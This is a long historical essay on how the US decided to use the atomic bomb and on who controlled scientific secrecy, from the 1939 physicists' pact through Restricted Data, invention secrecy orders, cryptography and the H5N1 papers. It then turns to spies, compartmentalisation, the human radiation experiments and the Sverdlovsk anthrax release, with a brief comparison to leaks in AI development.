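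Stimson took these recommendations to Truman on 6 June. In the same conversation he objected to the conventional bombing of Japanese cities, because he did not want the United States to gain a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also worried that the Air Forces would leave no undamaged city on which to demonstrate the new weapon's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson's diary contains no sign that either man considered the recommendations still open to debate.

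### The Scientific Panel's report of 16 June

Arthur Compton told his Chicago colleagues about the Interim Committee's conclusions, and some of them responded with the Franck Report, which proposed a demonstration. The committee asked its Scientific Panel for its opinion on the first use of the weapon. The panel's answer, *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), is less than a page and a half long.

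The four physicists reported that scientists' opinions ranged from a purely technical demonstration to the military attack most likely to bring surrender. They leaned towards the attack. They could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and asking for their suggestions on international cooperation.

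The panel then disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created, although its answer depended on how Japan's leaders would react. Oppenheimer acknowledged after the war that the panel "didn't know beans" about Japan's military situation. The physicists could judge whether a demonstration would work technically, but had little basis for predicting its effect in Tokyo. Their report did not compare an attack with changing the surrender terms or waiting to see the effect of a Soviet declaration of war.

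On 18 June Truman met the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the White House to consider invading Japan in November. The minutes mention "certain other matters", which probably included the bomb, but give no details. McCloy later recalled proposing that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor, and tell Japan about the bomb if it refused. In another account, he asked why the United States did not simply use the bomb. Even if McCloy's version is right, nobody seems to have written up his suggestion as an option.

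The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June. It accepted part of the panel's recommendation on openness by proposing that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam. It also recommended ending the British veto.

Other officials were still drafting a public warning to Japan. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (1945) records that Stimson, Forrestal and Grew discussed one on 26 June. According to a covering note published by the State Department, the draft did not refer to any new weapon and would need changes if the government issued it together with an attack.

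### British consent on 4 July

Britain consented to the bomb's use at a Pentagon meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, which managed atomic cooperation between the United States, Britain and Canada. Stimson chaired the meeting. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson represented Britain, C. D. Howe represented Canada, and Bush was the other American member. Groves, Harrison, the British ambassador Lord Halifax and the physicist James Chadwick attended by invitation.

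Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee took note. He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at Potsdam. The consent recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) named no city, date or number of bombs. Britain had a legal veto, but it approved the use of the bomb in general and left the Americans to decide the rest. By then the Americans had been planning the attack for months, and the first test was twelve days away.

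### The strike order of 25 July

The Army's air commanders wanted written authority before they used the atomic bomb on a city. Marshall was at Potsdam with Truman and Stimson, so on 22 July he asked his deputy in Washington, General Thomas Handy, for a draft order, which Groves wrote. On 25 July Marshall told Handy that Stimson had approved it, and Handy signed the order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific.

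Handy ordered Spaatz to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted visual bombing after about 3 August. The four permitted targets were Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki, which had replaced Kyoto. Spaatz was to drop additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". He therefore needed no permission from Washington for a second attack, and the pace of bombing depended on Groves's production schedule.

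Malloy thinks Truman almost certainly discussed the order beforehand, but how well Truman understood it is uncertain. On 24 July Stimson had shown him a telegram that listed the first bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and the second for about 24 August. These were plutonium bombs like the one tested in New Mexico. The telegram left out the uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Wellerstein thinks Truman may not have realised that two attacks would come in quick succession.

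Stimson and Truman also agreed again that day to spare Kyoto. Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be purely military. Groves's draft contained no such restriction, and the four cities on the list had large civilian populations.

The bomber that carried the second bomb, on 9 August, was meant to attack Kokura, but problems there led its crew to fly on to Nagasaki. Bernstein and another historian, Martin Sherwin, argue that officials in Washington could have avoided the second bombing if they had kept control of the weapon instead of delegating it to Groves.

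### Truman's order of 10 August

On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and that the Air Forces could drop it after 17 August, depending on the weather. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

Truman met his cabinet that afternoon to discuss Japan's first surrender offer. Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had announced an end to the atomic bombing. Truman said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Nobody knows exactly when Marshall wrote his note or how Truman's instruction reached him. Groves later claimed credit for the pause, but the documents from that week show him hurrying to get the next bomb ready.

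Truman had stopped the atomic attacks but had not ruled out more. On 13 August, Army planners discussed whether to save further bombs to support the invasion. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* describes a British report that Truman was considering a third atomic attack hours before he learned of the Japanese surrender.

### One decision, or a plan that nobody stopped?

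Stimson published the most influential account of the decision in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. An extract appears in New Jersey School Resources' *Ch 29 Document The Decision To Use The Atomic Bomb* (2025). Stimson described a deliberate process in which the Interim Committee considered the whole subject and unanimously recommended using the bomb. He and other defenders of the bombing argued that the alternative was an invasion with heavy casualties. Truman had already described the decision similarly, as a terrible one he had made at Potsdam.

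The committee's minutes support part of Stimson's account. Its members did meet, discuss a demonstration and agree on a recommendation. But they spent much of their time on other subjects, and according to Arthur Compton, using the bomb seemed a foregone conclusion from the start. There is no record of anyone asking Truman to choose between the bomb and an invasion. He reviewed the invasion plans on 18 June, after Stimson had brought him the recommendation to use the bomb, and preparations for both went ahead.

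Groves gave a very different description in a television interview around 1963. He complained that recent writers imagined the president had written a formal paper ordering the bomb's use at a certain place after a certain date, and said "that is not the way it was done". Wellerstein advises heavy scepticism about Groves's recollections, which tend to justify his own conduct. But the strike order supports his account on this point, since Groves drafted it, Stimson and Marshall approved it, and Handy signed it.

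Bernstein similarly finds from the documents that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real decision by choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

Their best evidence is about surrender terms. Stimson asked Truman at Potsdam to reassure the Japanese about the emperor, but Truman and Byrnes left the reassurance out of the Potsdam Declaration, the public ultimatum to Japan. Truman knew by then that the bomb worked and roughly when it would be ready, and he told Stimson that the schedule was his cue to issue the Declaration. He deliberately chose one offer to Japan over another, although the bombing would still have gone ahead if Japan had refused the alternative.

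Wellerstein agrees that the usual story of a presidential decision is misleading, but he gives more weight to what Truman misunderstood. He reads the journal entry of 25 July literally, as evidence that Truman believed the target was military. Bernstein and Richard Frank, another historian of the war's end, accept that this is possible but think Truman may instead have been deceiving himself. Wellerstein's reading would explain why Truman intervened so soon after reports of the destruction reached him. It is harder to reconcile with Stimson's visit on 6 June, when Stimson brought him the committee's advice to attack a plant surrounded by workers' homes, unless Stimson didn't mention the homes or Truman missed that detail.

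On the whole, the documents fit Bernstein's and Norris's account best. Officials had assumed since at least 1943 that they would use the bomb, and each group was asked a narrower question than the one before. But the sparing of Kyoto and the halt on 10 August show that Stimson or Truman could change the plan by insisting. Malloy argues that the build-up of earlier choices, some made through inaction, made last-minute changes difficult.

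### Custody and presidential authority after the war

The Interim Committee began planning permanent arrangements for atomic energy before the bombing of Hiroshima. On 19 July Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison discussed a bill for a nine-member atomic energy commission that would include two Army and two Navy officers. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) records that Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. General Kenneth Royall, who had helped to draft the bill, argued for strong military representation, partly because he thought Congress would then act faster. Harrison suggested letting the president hand the whole field to the military in a war or an emergency.

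In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave control of the project's plants and weapons to a commission of five civilians, which the president could direct to deliver bombs to the armed forces. In January 1948, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. Military leaders asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to them that year, and he refused. In September, the National Security Council adopted NSC 30, a policy that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president.

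Civilian custody did not last. Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force in April 1951, during the Korean War. Under his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, the armed forces took over most of the stockpile. Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, for example if an attack cut them off from the president. The president has kept the authority to order a nuclear attack, and no US statute requires him to obtain the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the secretary of defense first.

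## Who decides what stays secret?

Physicists made the first decisions about atomic secrecy, almost three years before Roosevelt approved production of a bomb. The Army took over during the war, and Congress wrote a permanent rule in 1946. American officials have since tried to restrict inventions, cryptography and influenza research, sometimes with legal power and sometimes only by request.

### The physicists' pact of 1939

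In the mid-1930s, years before anyone had split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard patented his ideas about chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Drawing on private papers and interviews, Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

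After the discovery of fission, Szilard wrote on 2 February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he proposed that nobody publish if uranium released neutrons when it split. He told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

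Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in mid-March Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed him again. Fermi agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia group's papers.

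On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that it would work.

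Joliot refused to join the secrecy agreement. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a letter that the *Physical Review* had published before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several reasons. A news release had wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. Joliot's team also disliked secrecy in principle, needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Weart thinks they might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

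The Columbia group then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. This was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries began officially supported research. The voluntary pact had depended on every laboratory that could do the experiment, so one laboratory's refusal was enough to end it.

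### Gregory Breit's committee

Szilard kept withholding what he could. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on nuclear reactors. In April he raised the issue of secrecy with the government's uranium committee, but an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

That May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But two Berkeley physicists had not noticed the connection between their work and fission, so in June they published an experiment that demonstrated the first step in making the element.

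The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system through the National Research Council, which advised on science policy. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who usually circulated them to a subcommittee of physicists and then told the editor whether to publish. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. According to the Smyth Report, the system was purely voluntary and very successful in preventing publication. By then France was collapsing, and even scientists who had opposed censorship a few months earlier accepted it.

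The most valuable secret from this period was probably a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson. It showed that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

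Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from a research institute concerned with risks from AI, more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, since that project fell far behind for other reasons.

Physicists also had to decide when to end the censorship. APS News (2024), the American Physical Society's newspaper, describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld research. Turner's paper appeared in 1946.

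### The Army and the Smyth Report

Most American physicists soon joined war work, which left Breit's subcommittee with few papers to review. Groves and his security officers took over decisions about what to keep secret, and they could dismiss or prosecute people inside the project. From June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic research.

Some of this secrecy came from civilians rather than the Army. In December 1942, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes this letter and argues that the secrecy kept out Congress and the public but not Stalin. A scientist who thought the rules too strict could complain to Groves or leave, but had no independent body to appeal to.

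Groves also planned the first large release of information. In 1944 he asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the project, to write the official account. In the summer of 1945 Stimson hesitated to publish it because it might help the Soviet Union. His advisers argued that it revealed little of military value and that, without it, scientists and reporters would release more in an uncontrolled way. Truman approved publication on 9 August, and the report came out three days later.

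Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens were responsible for national policy and needed to be informed, so he was writing for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. Groves set limits in his foreword, telling readers not to ask for more information and warning that anyone who disclosed or obtained it without authority would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

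### Why nuclear information is secret from the start

At the Interim Committee's meeting on 19 July 1945, Bush called the censorship provisions of the draft atomic energy bill too broad, according to notes published by the Atomic Archive. He wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. The committee generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if it restricted publication too tightly.

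Congress made much nuclear information secret by default in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It had revised the bill after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The act defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power. These data stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission removed them from the category, which it could do if publishing them would not harm national security.

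People call some information, such as bomb designs, "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to mark it first. The definition depends entirely on the subject, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published sources could have no right to publish it.

Even in the 1940s, non-experts could realistically work out how atomic bombs functioned from published research. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania who gave seminars on plutonium, reactors and the detonation of atomic bombs. None of them was an expert in these topics, and the youngest was 22. They worked from the large literature that physicists had published before the war.

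### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government asked a court to enforce the Restricted Data rule against *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for it about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that the article contained Restricted Data anyway, and under the Atomic Energy Act information could be Restricted Data even if it came from unclassified sources.

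*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) records that Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March 1979 forbidding *The Progressive* magazine to publish or communicate any Restricted Data in an article about the hydrogen bomb. He replaced the order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* quotes him as saying that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights". But he thought that a mistaken ruling in its favour could contribute to a nuclear war. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but believed it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner.

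In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found the magazine's case different, partly because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine appealed, and its defenders pointed out that the government itself had left a report with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

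In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from an amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, as EBSCO recounts. No higher court decided whether the government may stop a citizen from publishing his own deductions about nuclear weapons. The law remains in force, and publishers still can't be sure how a court would apply it.

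### Secrecy orders on inventions

Restricted Data covers one field, but the government can impose secrecy on a patent application in any field. It first used this power in the First World War, and again in the Second. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power available in peacetime. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that without the Act, the coming peace treaty with Japan would have automatically released the wartime secrets.

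Patent officials screen each application against a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Energy Department. The list is classified. A 1971 version, which the government later released, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

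While the order is in force, the inventor cannot publish, discuss or patent the invention. Someone who breaks the order risks prison, a fine and the loss of the patent. The agency must renew the order each year in peacetime. Inventors can ask for the order to be lifted and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks they are unlikely to win, because they may not know why the agency objected. They can also claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real". Few go to court, and even fewer challenge the law on constitutional grounds.

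At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which uses Patent Office figures. New orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024, and the Navy and Air Force requested most of the 2024 orders. These counts do not show whether agencies became stricter or had more sensitive applications to review.

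Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received 76 orders over those five years, ranging from none in 2024 to 29 in 2021. Private inventors have the strongest complaint, because they may not have known that their work was sensitive.

Nestor also doubts that secrecy orders work as well as they used to. American patent law lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. An agency may therefore impose secrecy on an invention that people in other countries have already read about.

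### The dispute over cryptography

The British discovery of public-key cryptography began in 1970, when James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal paper that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding it requires the original primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listened.

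GCHQ kept all this secret and apparently made little use of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year, three researchers at MIT announced a method closely related to Cocks's. GCHQ's secrecy did not stop the methods from becoming public, but it denied the British mathematicians credit until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

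The US National Security Agency (NSA) could not classify academic work that it neither owned nor controlled. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society that publishing such papers might break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that autumn, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be safer than a student if the government prosecuted. In 1978 the agency obtained secrecy orders on an invention by the computer scientist George Davida and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It gave up both within months after public protests.

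Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a compromise. He warned that open research could damage national security and suggested that the government might need a law for cryptography similar to the one for nuclear information. In 1981 a study group formed by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

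Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency seems to have asked for few changes. The arrangement gradually lost importance as the field grew and officials relied more on export controls. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox agreed, but reviewers had already received copies. One copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

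### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In 1985 President Ronald Reagan set a policy that the government should classify the results of federally funded basic research if it needed to restrict them. Otherwise researchers could normally publish. The policy left officials with few options when two groups submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do.

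The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the main conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The board could not enforce this. The journals were willing to wait, but they wanted a way to give the missing details to health officials and scientists who needed them, and the government couldn't set one up in time.

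A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to support Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made the work look less alarming than early reports had suggested. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

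The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier than the American board did. It treated his manuscript as a possible weapons export and required him to get a licence before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. If the government had refused, he would have had to challenge it in court or break the law to publish.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can appeal | Did secrecy hold? |
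|---|---|---|---|
| Pact of 1939 | Each laboratory | No appeal needed, since anyone could refuse | No |
| Breit's committee, from 1940 | Physicists and journal editors | No formal appeal, but authors could refuse | Largely |
| Army control in wartime | Groves and his superiors | Nobody outside the project | From the public, but not from Soviet spies |
| Restricted Data | Congress by definition; the Energy Department can release | A publisher, if the government goes to court | Not in the *Progressive* case |
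| Invention secrecy | The agency that objects | The inventor, to the Secretary of Commerce | Mostly unknown |
| GCHQ's discoveries | GCHQ | Nobody outside government | The methods for a few years, their British origin until 1997 |
| NSA review of papers | The author, after advice | No appeal needed | Not in the Merkle case |
| H5N1 review | The journals, after advice | No appeal needed in the United States | No, after the board changed its advice |

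Inventors can appeal, but the appeal goes to another member of the president's cabinet. People refused ordinary classified documents are somewhat better off, because they can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, though that panel has no power over Restricted Data.

Legal force was a poor guide to whether a secret lasted. Breit's committee had no legal power, but its secrecy held because the few people who could do the work mostly knew one another and feared the same enemy. In the *Progressive* case, the government had an injunction but still lost control of the information because other people could assemble it from public sources. Invention secrecy is harder to judge because outsiders cannot see the inventions that remain under orders, so they cannot check whether someone abroad has already published the same thing.

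## What did secrecy protect, and what did it cost?

Secrecy hid the atomic bomb from Germany and Japan, and from nearly all Americans, but not from the Soviet Union, then an ally. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army wanted to keep the enemy from learning of Allied interest in atomic weapons so that Germany would not speed up its own work and the bomb would come as a surprise. Security officers found no German or Japanese espionage against the project during the war, and no sabotage that they could trace to enemy agents.

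### Leaks and spies

Most of the 1,500 wartime leak investigations concerned careless talk, for which employees usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed the authorities by preaching about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The project also investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

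Counterintelligence agents caught some Soviet sources. By early 1943 they knew that communists at the Berkeley radiation laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and in 1944 they found a similar channel in Chicago. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into postings where they could do no harm. But the agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until late summer 1945, after the war had ended.

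The two most important spies at Los Alamos were physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, an American, was 19 when he offered to help the Soviet Union that October. Each described the implosion bomb to Soviet intelligence without knowing about the other, and Soviet scientists copied the American design for their first test in 1949. The National Counterintelligence Center dates Fuchs's first delivery to June 1945, but Ord lists him as the probable source of reports that reached Moscow as early as March 1943.

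One of those reports explained that reactors could make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Stimson briefed the Speaker of the House eleven months after that report, and Truman got his full briefing two years after it. Soviet intelligence had obtained a summary of the British feasibility report in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists or slightly earlier.

By a Soviet estimate, the spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages. Historians often say that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years, mainly because its scientists learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of after Hiroshima. If so, spying ended an American monopoly that would otherwise have lasted until 1950 or 1951. The time saved is hard to check, partly because the Soviet programme was also short of uranium. Kurchatov thought that ore seized in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward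 by about a year. Without enough ore, the spies might have saved less time overall, because scientists who finished their research sooner could still have had to wait for uranium.

Secrecy also revealed information to the Soviet Union. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. After the war, the first printing of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

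Applying this history to AI, Ord expects key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. If so, a leading developer could not build a powerful system first and work out how to control it afterwards, because its competitors would be too close behind. He concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as sympathisers in Western universities, and that no other power spied so well. His range is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one very good intelligence service spying on one target.

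### Working without the whole picture

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also believed it made people more efficient by keeping their minds on their own jobs. His staff divided up blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one set. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge received a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. A written agreement of June 1943 specified who at the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could exchange information, and barred them from discussing production reactors, weapons or schedules.

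Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, described a dangerous result of these rules in a 1975 lecture. The people handling enriched uranium at Oak Ridge did not know what it was for. Senior officers knew roughly how much a bomb would need and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a far smaller amount dissolved in a tank could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers wheeling such solutions around and warned of the danger.

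Los Alamos calculated the safe limits and sent Feynman to explain them. To do so, he had to tell the plant's engineers how neutrons behave, which the rules forbade. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff understood the danger. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

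Feynman was a practised storyteller looking back thirty years, and he may have embellished some details, but the danger was real. A chain reaction in a tank could have killed people nearby with radiation, though it would not have exploded like a bomb. An accident of this kind at Oak Ridge in 1958 irradiated eight workers.

Compartmentalisation probably also slowed the project. Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier, but that nobody had put together what different groups knew about producing uranium-235. His figure cannot be tested, and he had quarrelled with Groves for years. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month because the policy depressed him and, he wrote, tied three hands behind the laboratory's back. James Franck admitted in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but he thought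 it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Because Los Alamos let its senior scientists hear about the whole problem, the worst delays were probably between sites.

The rules also limited who could think about policy. In 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided against giving American scientists this role, and Bush instructed them not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, since some of the best early thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists. He suggests that the government should have commissioned their advice while making clear that it might not follow it.

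### The radiation experiments

During and shortly after the war, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected at least seventeen hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbed and excreted it. The injections were not meant to treat the patients. The results later helped set safety rules for people who worked with plutonium.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He said it would reveal nothing beyond what the guidelines already allowed. A declassification officer at the new Atomic Energy Commission refused the following February, writing that the report's cold, scientific tone would have a very poor effect on the public and that the experimenters and the government might face "a devastating lawsuit". ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, part of a presidential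 committee's report, concludes that the Commission kept the document secret for these reasons and not as a defence against foreign powers.

A Commission memo from the same year told officials to release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). In July 1947 the Argonne laboratory in Illinois asked again about releasing the plutonium reports. Its biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest in releasing them. The Commission refused again, this time because the plutonium had not been given as treatment.

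In 1947 Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, set conditions for future experiments in two letters. Researchers had to expect some benefit to the patient and document the patient's agreement. The second letter called for "informed consent in writing". Secret experiments that met these conditions could be declassified. The plutonium injections did not meet them, so a rule meant to protect patients became a reason to keep the injections secret. Few of the Commission's own researchers seem to have received the rule. A fuller report on the injections, completed in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971.

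President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in January 1994, and it published its findings in October 1995, according to the Department of Energy. The committee accepted that some of the secrecy had been justified, and found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of a human radiation study. But it also documented deception. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, denied sponsoring human experiments, and researchers used a cover story when they collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure nuclear fallout. Presidential orders had limited classification to national security since 1951, yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

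The government had also deliberately released radiation into the environment. Auditors knew of thirteen releases in late 1993, but the departments of defence and energy later disclosed many more. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1995) mentions 250 near Pueblo lands in New Mexico, the full details of which came out only in 1994. Some exposures may never come to light. A Department of Energy report quotes the committee's finding that the government "did not routinely undertake to create records" that would let people account for secret programmes later. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee recommended compensation for subjects who had suffered physical harm, and for those from whom officials had hidden the experiments to avoid liability or embarrassment.

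The same agency was responsible for the experiments, bore their legal risks and decided whether to declassify them. A declassification officer who worried about lawsuits was doing what the agency wanted. The patients could not object because they did not know there was anything to declassify.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) puts the number at over 100. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The truth would have exposed a weapons programme that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. Local doctors treated the victims without knowing the source of the spores, and the KGB later removed hospital records.

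The meat story lasted thirteen years. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, examined the official account in the 1980s and found it plausible. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then visited the city and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. In 1994 they reported in *Science* that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line.

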